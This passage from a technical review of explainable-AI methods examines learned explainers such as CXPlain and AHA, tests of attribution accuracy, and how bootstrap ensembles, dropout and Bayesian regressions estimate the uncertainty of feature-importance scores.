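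Training can also run into memory limits. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to train FastSHAP for a text classifier, with BERT, a pretrained language model, as the explainer. The explainer and the target model both had to fit in GPU memory, which left room for only one text at a time with 32 subsets. Training was unstable and took three days on an A100 GPU. CXPlain doesn't need both models in memory at once because it finishes querying the target model before training starts.

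### AHA: training on the test itself

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer to do well in exclusion and inclusion tests directly. Their method, AHA, has no precomputed targets. Each training step works as follows:

1. The explainer produces an importance map for an image and a class.
2. A grid divides the map into regions, and the program averages the scores in each one. The grid varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 regions.
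3. The program ranks the regions and creates partly masked images at 16 levels of removal, some without the top regions and some with only those regions.
4. The target model classifies these images, and the program adjusts the explainer to lower the probability of the class in the exclusion images and raise it in the inclusion images.

The training loss is the exclusion score minus the inclusion score, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks in the map. Ranking hinders gradient descent because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the order, and therefore the loss, unchanged. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly in first place and partly in second. Ignoring the random noise that AHA adds during training, if two regions score 0.9 and 0.4, the mask for the top region covers 56% of the higher-scoring region and 44% of the other. If they score 5 and 0, it covers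 92% and 8%. Small changes in the scores now change the masks gradually, and the explainer learns to separate important regions clearly from the rest.

AHA avoids two of CXPlain's weaknesses because its training signal comes from removing many regions together and doesn't require correct answers. But it needs gradients from the target model during training, so it can't explain a random forest.

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with a vision transformer as the target model. The table gives the average scores with black, grey and blurred replacements. LeGrad is a gradient method for transformers. ViT-CX and TIS remove patches of the image, and MDA searches for the best ranking of the patches separately for each image.

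| Method | Exclusion | Inclusion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with refinement | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

In a single pass, AHA had the best exclusion score of the unrefined methods, while TIS had a better inclusion score. Refining AHA with three further training steps on the image being explained put it ahead on both scores. These steps query the target model again, so AHA loses most of its speed.

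AHA trains on these scores, so some advantage was to be expected. Schinagl and colleagues also tried measures that it does not train on. ROAD fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, so that the shape of the mask reveals less. On this measure, AHA scored 0.555, TIS 0.543 and MDA 0.498. On MAS, which also takes the size of the importance scores into account, MDA led AHA by 0.497 to 0.471. AHA's advantage therefore extends beyond the measures it trains on, but not to every test. The order of TIS and MDA also depends on the test. TIS beat MDA on inclusion by 0.638 to 0.611 in the main comparison, but lost by 0.761 to 0.856 in a test with MDA's choice of images and replacements.

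AHA's training took about 4.5 hours. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that, with training included, AHA takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 images, TIS after 14,000 and ViT-CX after 19,000. These figures are based on elapsed time, but training used four GPUs and the explanations one. Counting GPU time roughly quadruples them, to between 4,800 and 77,000 images. Halving the number of removal levels to 8 cuts training to about 2 hours and the number of images needed by more than half, with a small loss of quality. AHA never becomes faster overall than Grad-CAM or LeGrad, because both take less time per image than AHA does after training.

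The comparison includes no other learned explainer, so it can't show whether AHA is more accurate than CXPlain or FastSHAP.

### Known answers and human users

*WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanations on hand-built models that detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule, so the features each model uses are known exactly. Any difference between an explanation and the known answer must therefore be the explanation's error, which is not true of tests that compare explanations with the true cause of a label. GNNExplainer and the learned PGExplainer mostly failed to beat random scores, while gradient methods and sampled Shapley values did far better. PGExplainer was also the only method that did not behave ideally on molecules without the group. These results are evidence against PGExplainer but not against the whole learned approach, since PGExplainer, unlike CXPlain and Gem, does not train on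 removal effects. Even Integrated Gradients made errors, such as ranking a carbon atom outside the group above part of the group.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations that score well in such tests help people. They compared eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ in how they remove features, and trained explainers to compute all of them so that differences in calculation would not affect the comparison. The explainers closely reproduced KernelSHAP's results. When removed features were replaced with zeros, the explainers recovered KernelSHAP's top-ranked feature about 90% of the time.

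The study then had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews, some with explanations and some without. None of the eight definitions made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Exclusion scores and other standard measures poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. A low exclusion score is therefore no evidence that an explanation will improve anyone's decisions, and a fast explainer could give more people unjustified confidence.

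### Retraining after removal

When a classifier fails on an image with missing pixels, the cause may be the lost information or the image's difference from the training images. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2018 to separate the two. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy indicates that information is missing.

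But ROAR tests which features are informative, and the target model may not use all of them. In the example of the patient with two identical thermometer readings, the target model uses only the first, so a correct explanation ranks that reading highest. When it is removed, the new model learns to use the second reading and is just as accurate, so ROAR treats the correct explanation as a bad one. The new model may also recognise the class from the pattern of features that were removed.

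ROAR can also miss differences between methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares its gradient method for tabular data with other methods. The methods were within about 1.7% of each other in a ROAR test of their overall feature rankings, even though they differed in how accurately they explained individual predictions.

ROAR requires an explanation for every training image, so learned explainers suit it. At the speeds above, KernelSHAP would take nearly 16 days to explain the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while CXPlain would take 9 hours, almost all of it to train the explainer. But an explainer may be more accurate on the images it was trained on than on new ones, in which case ROAR would remove more information from the training images than from the test images. A tester can prevent this by training several explainers and explaining each image with one that was not trained on it.

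### Randomisation checks

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. According to Picard and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by randomising the weights step by step, and in a separate check they trained networks on random labels. Some methods produced maps that depended only on the input image. Such a map can't explain why a particular network recognised a gorilla, even if it outlines the gorilla neatly.

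CXPlain always fails the simplest version of this check because its explainer takes only the input, so its output stays the same when the target model's weights change. For a fair test, the developer has to compute new targets with the randomised model and train a new explainer on them. If the new maps resemble the old ones, the explainer's architecture or the images determine the maps more than the target model does. Even a meaningless score passes this check if it changes with the weights.

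Two experiments with AHA come close to such a check. In one, Schinagl and colleagues retrained the target model on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The new model's accuracy on sunglasses images with the circle rose to 100%. In a single pass, the explainer trained for the original model still highlighted the usual features, so an auditor who relied on that pass would have missed the shortcut. The explainer's maps shifted to the circle only after several refinement steps with the new model.

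In the other, they used an explainer trained for one vision transformer to explain another. The inclusion score minus the exclusion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on the right model. Schinagl and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it reduces the need for retraining, and they suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar parts of an object. But 0.650 was also higher than the 0.624 for MDA, which optimised its map for each image using the right model. An explainer can therefore do very well in these tests by finding the object, without learning anything specific to the model it explains.

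Importance maps can look alike even when the calculations behind them differ. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradient-type explanations as collections of paths from the output back to the input. When a network's weights were randomised layer by layer, these paths could differ clearly from those of the trained network even where the maps looked alike. This comparison requires the path of the calculation, which a learned explainer like CXPlain does not provide, so a tester can compare only its maps.

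### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for a rich enough class of models, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, however accurate their scores are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

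Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ be two models with one feature and a baseline of 0. At $x = 1$, both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 for the feature in both models. If $x$ then increases to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 while $g$ falls to 0.88. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether a small increase in $x$ will raise or lower the output.

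The theorem applies to FastSHAP's target, Shapley values, so better training can't remove the limit. It doesn't formally cover CXPlain, whose shares add up to 1 however much the output changes, or AHA, which learns a ranking, but both have a similar limit. CXPlain's targets for an input depend on only $d+1$ evaluations of the model, so two models that agree on those evaluations get the same targets even if they differ everywhere else.

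Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question, because one can answer it better by evaluating the model repeatedly than by using a more complex attribution method.

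## Uncertainty from an ensemble of explainers

A user can't tell from a single explainer's output which scores it has predicted badly, so CXPlain trains several explainers and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. Using an ensemble this way doesn't depend on CXPlain's training target, so it would work for other learned explainers too. One NeurIPS reviewer found the uncertainty estimates disconnected from the paper's main contribution.

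### The bootstrap procedure

Ideally, a developer would collect many new training sets, train an explainer on each and see how much the scores vary. The bootstrap imitates this with a single training set:

1. Draw $N$ inputs at random from the $N$ training inputs, with replacement.
2. Train an explainer on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps until there are $M$ explainers.
4. Pass a new input through all $M$ explainers and collect the $M$ scores for each feature.

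Drawing with replacement selects some inputs several times and leaves others out, so each explainer sees about 63% of the distinct inputs. Schwab and Karlen report the median of the $M$ scores as the feature's importance. For a 90% interval, they take the 5% and 95% quantiles, and they use its width as the uncertainty:

$$u_i = q_{95\%}\big(a_i^{(1)}, \dots, a_i^{(M)}\big) - q_{5\%}\big(a_i^{(1)}, \dots, a_i^{(M)}\big),$$

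where $a_i^{(m)}$ is the score that explainer $m$ gives to feature $i$.

The median scores may not add up to 1, even though each explainer's scores do. For example, if three explainers output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7.

Each interval also describes only one feature, so the intervals can hide agreement about the ranking. Suppose five explainers give feature A scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and each gives feature B 0.05 less. The intervals overlap for most of their width, even though every explainer ranks A above B. A user who cares about the order can count how many explainers agree on it.

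### What five scores show about the tails

Suppose five explainers score the same feature at 0.30, 0.34, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.50. The median is 0.35. The 5% and 95% points fall between scores, so a program has to interpolate. The usual linear rule gives an interval from 0.308 to 0.482, with a width of 0.174.

This interval is narrower than the range of the five scores, and even that range is too narrow. The score of a sixth explainer from the same process is equally likely to take any of the six ranks, and four of those are inside the range, so the range contains the sixth score only 67% of the time. Five explainers have only a 4% chance of including at least one score from the lowest 5% of possible scores and at least one from the highest 5%.

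With linear interpolation, the nominal 90% interval contains a further explainer's score with a probability of about

$$0.9 \times \frac{M-1}{M+1}.$$

The formula is exact if the scores are spread evenly over a range, and approximate otherwise. It gives 60% for 5 explainers, 81% for 20 and 88% for 100. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar value for 20 in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They ran one network repeatedly with random units switched off and computed an explanation each time. Nominal 90% intervals from 20 of these explanations contained 82% of the others.

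With 19 explainers, the range from the lowest score to the highest contains a twentieth explainer's score exactly 90% of the time. *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) gives 1,000 resamples as typical for bootstrap intervals, far more than 19, but its method does not train a neural network for each resample.

All these percentages concern another explainer's score. They do not show how often the interval contains the correct share, which is what a user wants to know.

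### The test on handwritten digits

Schwab and Karlen tested whether wide intervals go with large errors, using 100 unseen images of 8s and 3s from MNIST. They ranked the parts of each image by how much removing each one lowered the log odds, and compared this ranking with the explainers' ranking. The rank error of feature $i$ is the difference between its two places:

$$\text{RE}_i = \big|\,\text{rank}_{\text{true}}(i) - \text{rank}_{\text{explainer}}(i)\,\big|.$$

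Schwab and Karlen computed the correlation between interval width and rank error for the top 2.5% of pixels by true effect. They excluded pixels whose removal did not lower the log odds. A block that ranks third by its true effect but tenth by the explainers' estimates has a rank error of 7.

Correlations were significantly higher with five explainers than with randomly chosen uncertainty values, and significantly higher with 100 explainers than with five (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). For three images, maps of the interval widths from 100 explainers also looked similar to maps of the rank errors.

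However, each image supplies very few points. The explainers score blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, so an image has 196 scores, and 2.5% of those is about five. If width and error were unrelated, about one image in seven would still show a correlation above 0.6 by chance, assuming normally distributed values. Combining 100 images makes up for much of this noise, but the p-values don't show how strong the relationship is, because with five points per image, an average correlation of around 0.3 would typically be enough for a p-value of 0.001.

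The gain from using 100 explainers instead of 5 comes partly from measuring the interval width more precisely. For normally distributed scores, the width varies by chance by more than a third of its average with five explainers, and by about 9% with 100. A less noisy width correlates better with the error, even if the additional explainers capture no new kind of uncertainty.

Random numbers are also an easy baseline to beat. Among the blocks with the largest true effects, an explainer's serious mistakes are mostly scores that are too low, so a low score already suggests a large rank error. The test doesn't show whether interval width predicts errors better than the score alone. It also leaves out unimportant blocks that receive high scores, and these errors are the most likely to mislead someone who looks only at the highest-scoring blocks.

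### Correlation and coverage

Schwab and Karlen argue that well-calibrated uncertainty estimates should correlate highly with the rank errors. But a high correlation does not imply good calibration, because correlation does not depend on scale. Doubling the width of every interval would change how many of them contain the true value without changing the correlation.

| Widths | Correlation with the error | Coverage |
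|---|---|---|
| Halved | unchanged | 33% |
| Original | unchanged | 60% |
| Doubled | unchanged | 91% |

The table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the original intervals contain the true value 60% of the time. All three sets of intervals would get the same result in Schwab and Karlen's test, but only the doubled intervals come close to the stated 90% coverage.

Even perfectly calibrated interval widths may not correlate strongly with the size of the errors, because a feature with a wide interval can still happen to have an accurate score. If the errors are normal and the widths have a standard deviation of half their mean, the correlation is only about 0.5. If every feature is equally uncertain, all the widths are the same and the correlation is undefined.

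A correlation is enough for decisions that need only a ranking, such as which explanations to check first, but not for claiming with 90% confidence that a feature's share lies between 0.31 and 0.48.

### Comparing the intervals with directly computed scores

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Schwab and Karlen had not computed the true importance scores for the test set and checked whether the intervals were calibrated to them. In the paper, they explain that they compare rankings because correct scores for individual features are usually unavailable. That is true of correct explanations of neural networks in general, but the scores CXPlain is trained to estimate can be computed for any input with a known answer. For 100 test images with 196 blocks each, this takes 19,700 evaluations of the target model and gives 19,600 scores to compare with the intervals.

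The interval always misses the true share of a feature that has no effect, such as a black background block in a digit image, because that share is exactly zero and the explainer's scores are always positive. A tester should therefore allow a small tolerance or report the coverage for these features separately.

Nobody appears to have published a coverage test of CXPlain's intervals, but researchers have run similar tests for other explanations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) uses simulated data to measure the coverage of bootstrap intervals for explanations based on a limited sample of model queries. Its intervals balanced width and coverage better than those from ordinary regression formulas or existing Bayesian methods. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Bostrom and colleagues,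 2023) trains regression models to approximate SHAP scores and gives the approximations intervals with a coverage guarantee. This is close to what the reviewer proposed, though the intervals do not come from an ensemble's spread.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, compared the spread of an ensemble with scores that take much more computation. They trained 20 explainers to predict Shapley values, using the same training procedure with different random seeds. Their uncertainty measure for each input was the variance of the 20 scores, averaged over all features. As a second measure, they trained a single network to predict the explainer's error. Both measures identified inputs with poor explanations. The table shows the explainer's mean squared error for all inputs and for the half with the lowest uncertainty.

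| Prediction task | All inputs | Least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

This is better evidence than the digit test because it uses the size of the errors and covers four datasets, but it still tests only an ordering of inputs. Part of the success may also come from scale, because inputs with larger Shapley values tend to have larger errors and variances.

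Monteiro Paes and colleagues then use the ordering to decide which explanations to improve. For inputs with high uncertainty, they query the target model again and average the new estimates with the explainer's scores, using weights chosen on separate data. In one example, a text classifier classified a lukewarm review of a pizza as negative. The explainer failed to highlight the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". The combined explanation highlighted "not amazing" and reduced the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. A CXPlain user could similarly compute the removal effects directly whenever the intervals are wide.

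A developer could rescale CXPlain's widths to make them meaningful in absolute terms. For example, if intervals on held-out inputs must be 1.8 times as wide to contain 90% of the directly computed shares, the developer can multiply all later widths by 1.8. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) develops this kind of correction for regression ensembles in general. The correction holds on average for inputs like the held-out ones, so it may fail for a particular group of patients or after the data change.

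### Errors that every explainer shares

The difference between one explainer's score and the share that a flawless removal method would give has four parts:

$$a - \omega^{*} = \underbrace{(a - \bar a)}_{\text{variation}} + \underbrace{(\bar a - \bar\omega)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{(\bar\omega - \omega)}_{\text{unknown answer}} + \underbrace{(\omega - \omega^{*})}_{\text{removal}}$$

Here $a$ is the explainer's score, $\bar a$ the average score of many explainers trained the same way, $\bar\omega$ the target share averaged over the possible answers, $\omega$ the target share for the actual answer, and $\omega^{*}$ the share from a flawless removal. The ensemble's spread measures only the variation between explainers. This variation comes from the limited training data, which the resampling simulates, and from random steps in training, such as the network's starting weights.

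Comparing explainers doesn't reveal learning errors that they all make. If a perceptron is too simple to represent the shares, 100 perceptrons can all give the same wrong score. A figure in *But Are You Sure* shows a similar effect with models of the data rather than explainers. The simulated data had two highly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome, and linear models fitted to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated that feature's importance.

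Because the answer is unknown, even an ensemble of perfect explainers can give an interval that misses the correct share. In the earlier example of a feature whose share was 0.8 or 0.3 depending on the answer, all the explainers output close to 0.65 if they have enough data. An interval from 0.64 to 0.66 contains neither 0.8 nor 0.3, so its coverage for such inputs is zero. More training data narrows the interval but doesn't correct this.

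All the explainers in an ensemble share the same removal errors, because Schwab and Karlen's software trains them with one removal method and one loss. If black squares change a patch's target share from 0.80 to 0.63, every explainer learns 0.63, and a coverage test that uses the same black squares misses the error. A developer can see how much the removal method matters by training separate ensembles with different methods, though each method requires another $N(d+1)$ target-model evaluations.

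The spread also cannot show that the target model has been updated, because the old explainers still produce the same scores with the same narrow intervals.

The intervals can be too wide because they describe how much individual explainers vary, while the reported score is a median, in which much of the random variation cancels out. Suppose limited data causes a standard deviation of 0.03 and random training causes one of 0.04. Single explainers then have a standard deviation of 0.05, but the median of 100 explainers has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 from one original dataset to another. Without a coverage test, we don't know whether the extra width makes up for the errors that the intervals leave out.

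### Ensembles without resampling, and dropout

A simpler method is to train every explainer on all the data and change only the random seed, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did. Each explainer learns from all the distinct inputs instead of 63% of them, so it is likely to be more accurate. But the spread no longer includes the effect of which training set was drawn. If training always leads to nearly the same network, the explainers will agree even when the dataset is small.

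Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative to an ensemble that needs only one trained explainer. Unlike ordinary dropout, it keeps switching off random units after training, so repeated passes through the network give different scores. Schwab and Karlen mention this option but warn that its uncertainty estimates may not always be as good as an ensemble's.

The spread of scores from dropout depends on the fraction of units switched off, which developers usually choose for accuracy. For the digits, CXPlain's perceptron had a dropout rate of 4.01%, which switches off about 10 of its 252 hidden units in each pass. Its U-net had a rate of 0.001%, so repeated passes would give almost identical scores whether or not they were correct. A developer could raise the rate to widen the intervals, but would need directly computed shares to decide how wide they should be.

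Chen and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble of target models, not explainers, for explaining classifiers that detect faults in electrical signals. They averaged occlusion maps over five networks with different random seeds, or over 20 dropout passes through one network, and measured how much the average map overlapped with the faulty part of the signal. On the seven harder types of fault, the overlap was 0.299 for the ensemble, 0.252 for dropout and 0.257 for a single ordinary network. They also measured the share of all importance that fell inside the faulty part, where dropout was best at 0.184 and the ensemble worst at 0.147. Neither method was clearly better, and both measures assess the accuracy of the average map, not the quality of the uncertainty.

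Chen and colleagues also changed the inputs. When they added noise with a hundredth of the signal's power, the correlation between the ensemble's original and new average maps dropped to 0.11 on the harder faults, and the overlap with the faulty part fell by 0.10. Averaging over five networks therefore did not keep the explanations stable. The experiment measured how much the explanations changed, but not whether the five networks disagreed more when their explanations got worse. A learned explainer could be tested for this by computing the shares directly for both the original and the altered inputs, and checking whether its intervals widen as its errors grow.

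Explainers often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs because the training data did not determine what they should output there, but this is not guaranteed. For example, explainers trained only on data from adults may all give the same wrong scores for a newborn.

### What an ensemble costs

A bootstrap ensemble requires $M$ training runs, plus $M$ passes for each explanation. The developer computes the target shares only once, because every resample draws from the same set of inputs.

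| Method | Training runs | Passes per explanation | Variation it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | limited data and random training |
| Ensemble with different seeds | $M$ | $M$ | random training |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | as many as the user chooses | units switched off |
| Network that predicts the error | 2 | 2 | none; it estimates the error directly |

Schwab and Karlen's perceptron for the digits took 4.8 minutes to train. Training five one after another would take 24 minutes, and training 100 would take 8 hours. The runs are independent, so a developer with several machines can do them in parallel.

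The number of passes matters more to someone who chose a learned explainer for its speed. Direct removal takes 197 evaluations for an image with 196 blocks, so running 100 explainers saves only about half the time if each is as fast as the target model. For a table with 30 features, direct removal takes 31 evaluations, fewer than the ensemble's 100 passes, and has no learning error to estimate.

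## Other sources of uncertainty and how they are measured

The spread of a bootstrap ensemble measures how much the scores would change if the developer retrained the explainer. Users often have other questions, such as whether more queries would have changed the scores, whether an equally accurate target model would have produced different ones, and how far the scores are from the exact values. Each question requires a different kind of interval.

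### Sampling error

Methods that query the target model on random alterations of an input give slightly different scores each time. Slack (2022) illustrated the problem in a seminar with two LIME explanations of the same prediction, one based on 200 queries and the other on 2,000.

If the score is an average, its standard error is easy to compute. For a Shapley value estimated from $n$ random orders of the features, let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of the changes in output that feature $i$ causes. Then

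$$\text{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

When either a cough or a fever is enough for the prediction, $s_i$ is 0.5 for both. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.05 and a typical 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60. Narrowing the interval to 0.49–0.51 takes about 10,000 orders.

KernelSHAP's scores come from a regression, so there is no list of changes whose standard deviation can be taken. Covert and Lee, in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), suggest splitting the sampled subsets into small batches and running a separate regression on each. The variance of a score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of subsets, so the variation between batches can be used to estimate the variance of the final score. For example, if scores from batches of 100 subsets have a standard deviation of 0.07, the score from 5,000 subsets has a standard deviation of about 0.0099. The final regression uses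 the same subsets, so calculating a confidence interval requires no further queries to the model.

Covert and Lee also propose stopping the sampling when the largest standard deviation is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores in the example range from −0.2 to 0.6, the largest standard deviation has to fall to 0.008, which takes about 7,700 subsets. A user who only needs the most important features can stop earlier, once those features' intervals no longer overlap with the others. *SHAP@k* (2023) develops methods for this task that guarantee the selected features are probably the top $k$, up to a small tolerance.

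A trained explainer's output has no sampling error of this kind, but its training targets can have some. With marginal removal, for example, a developer can use standard errors to decide how many replacement values to draw.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced the regressions in LIME and KernelSHAP with Bayesian ones. A Bayesian regression starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible scores, and updates it with the results of the queries. The updated distribution, the posterior, gives a range of plausible scores for each feature. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP share the model

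$$f(z) = z^\top \phi + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right).$$

Here $z$ describes an altered input, $\phi$ contains the scores, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the altered input. In BayesLIME, inputs close to the original have the highest weights. The prior centres every score on zero. After the queries, the best estimate of the scores is

$$\hat\phi = V Z^\top W y, \qquad V = \big(Z^\top W Z + I\big)^{-1},$$

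where $Z$ has one row for each altered input, $W$ contains the weights and $y$ the target model's outputs. A 95% credible interval for feature $i$ is approximately $\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{V_{ii}}$, with $\sigma$ estimated from how badly the linear model fits the outputs.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Slack and colleagues use this to calculate from a first batch of queries how many more a user needs to reach a chosen width. If 200 queries give an interval 0.20 wide, an interval 0.05 wide takes about 16 times as many, or 3,200. To choose its queries, BayesLIME generates a pool of altered inputs and favours those for which the linear model's prediction is most uncertain.

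A credible interval measures how precisely the user knows the best linear approximation to the target model, but that approximation may be poor even when the interval is narrow. If random queries switch the cough and the fever on and off, an ordinary linear regression gives each symptom a score of 0.5, but its prediction is wrong by 0.25 for all four combinations of symptoms. The 95% interval for each score is about 0.20 wide with 100 queries and 0.02 wide with 10,000, but the predictions are still wrong by 0.25.

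### EAGLE: choosing informative queries

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, argue that BayesLIME's choice of queries ignores how far each altered input is from the original. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same Bayesian regression but selects the query with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the scores. They prove that for a linear model this amounts to choosing the altered input with the highest value of

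$$\pi(z)\, z^\top V z.$$

The second factor, $z^\top V z$, is large when the regression is still uncertain about the combination of features that an altered input would test. BayesLIME also uses this factor, but EAGLE multiplies it by the input's weight. If one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.8, EAGLE selects the second because the products are 0.10 and 0.24, whereas BayesLIME would select the first. In the experiments, EAGLE started with 10 random queries and then repeatedly selected the best 10 from a pool of 1,000 candidates, up to a total of 500 queries.

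Chugh and colleagues measured uncertainty by D-efficiency, the average factor by which the queries reduce the variance in $V$. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500, or 22% to 38% fewer. When both used 500 queries, EAGLE's D-efficiency was about 1.5 times BayesLIME's, which would make a typical interval about 18% narrower if the linear model fits equally well.

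However, D-efficiency is a weak test of the intervals. $V$ depends on the altered inputs and their weights but not on the target model's outputs, so EAGLE would choose the same queries for any target model. D-efficiency therefore measures how well the queries cover the possible combinations of features, which is what EAGLE optimises. This measure also rose steadily when Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior, even though the explanations became less consistent on three of the four tabular datasets at the strongest setting. A direct test would count how often the intervals contain the scores obtained from a very large number of queries.

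The stability results are more informative. Chugh and colleagues explained 50 inputs from each dataset several times and compared the top five features from each pair of runs. The stability score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two, so two lists that share four features score 0.67 and identical lists score 1.

| Data | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Best of the other methods |
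|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.834 (Tilia) |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | 0.721 (Tilia) |
| Census income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | 0.783 (Tilia) |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.648 (BayLIME) |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.749 (US-LIME) |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 0.920 (GLIME) |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four of the six datasets. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model, was more stable on COMPAS, and GLIME, which samples only close to the original input, was more stable on ImageNet. On the tabular data, BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME, so credible intervals do not by themselves make an explanation more repeatable. A stable method is not necessarily accurate, since one that always returned the same five features would score 1 for stability.

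Choosing queries takes time. With 500 queries on COMPAS, LIME took 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.16 and BayesLIME 14.56. At LIME's speed, a user could make roughly 40,000 random queries in the time EAGLE takes to choose and make 500, and would probably get a more precise score than EAGLE's. EAGLE is therefore more useful when each query is slow or costs money, as with a large commercial model.

Chugh and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the permitted error. The proof assumes that the target model is linear near the input, apart from random noise, so it does not cover a model that responds to either a cough or a fever.

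### Equally accurate target models

Retraining a target model can change its explanations without changing its accuracy. When two thermometers always agree, every model of the form

$$f(x) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

makes the same predictions, whatever the value of $w$. The random starting weights or the order of the training data may determine which value a particular training run produces. Under marginal removal, the score of the first thermometer for a patient with a fever is $0.5w$, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Under conditional removal, both thermometers have a Shapley value of 0.25 for every $w$. Conditional removal evaluates a model only on realistic inputs, so models that agree on all of those get the same scores.

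When models' scores differ under marginal removal, each set of scores still describes its own model correctly. But a bank that retrains its model every month may give customers different reasons for the same decision.

Measuring this variation directly means training many target models on resampled data and explaining each one. With CXPlain, every target model needs new training targets and a new explainer. For 20 target models, 10,000 inputs and 100 features, that means 40 training runs and 20.2 million target-model evaluations. The spread in the resulting importance estimates also includes the variation between explainers.

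### Interval-valued SHAP for trees

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for decision trees and random forests that avoids retraining. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, and its prediction is the share of training examples in that leaf that belong to the target class. The method keeps the questions fixed and calculates how the scores would change if the training data had included a few more examples of unknown class.

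If a leaf contains $N$ training examples, $n$ of them in the target class, then adding $m$ examples of unknown class puts its prediction in the interval

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

Small leaves cause most of the uncertainty. With two added examples, a leaf with 3 of 5 examples in the target class gets an interval from 0.43 to 0.71, while a leaf with 300 of 500 gets one from 0.598 to 0.602.

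With the questions fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, with weights that don't depend on those predictions. The user chooses the number of added examples, $s$. In the pessimistic version, the program places them one at a time in whichever leaf moves the score furthest. For a single tree, this gives the widest interval, because each additional example in the same leaf has a smaller effect. A milder version averages over random placements.

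Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a tree that predicts diabetes with 76% accuracy. The table shows how strongly the three main features supported the tree's classification of a 21-year-old patient as not diabetic, with two added examples.

| Feature | Score | Pessimistic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

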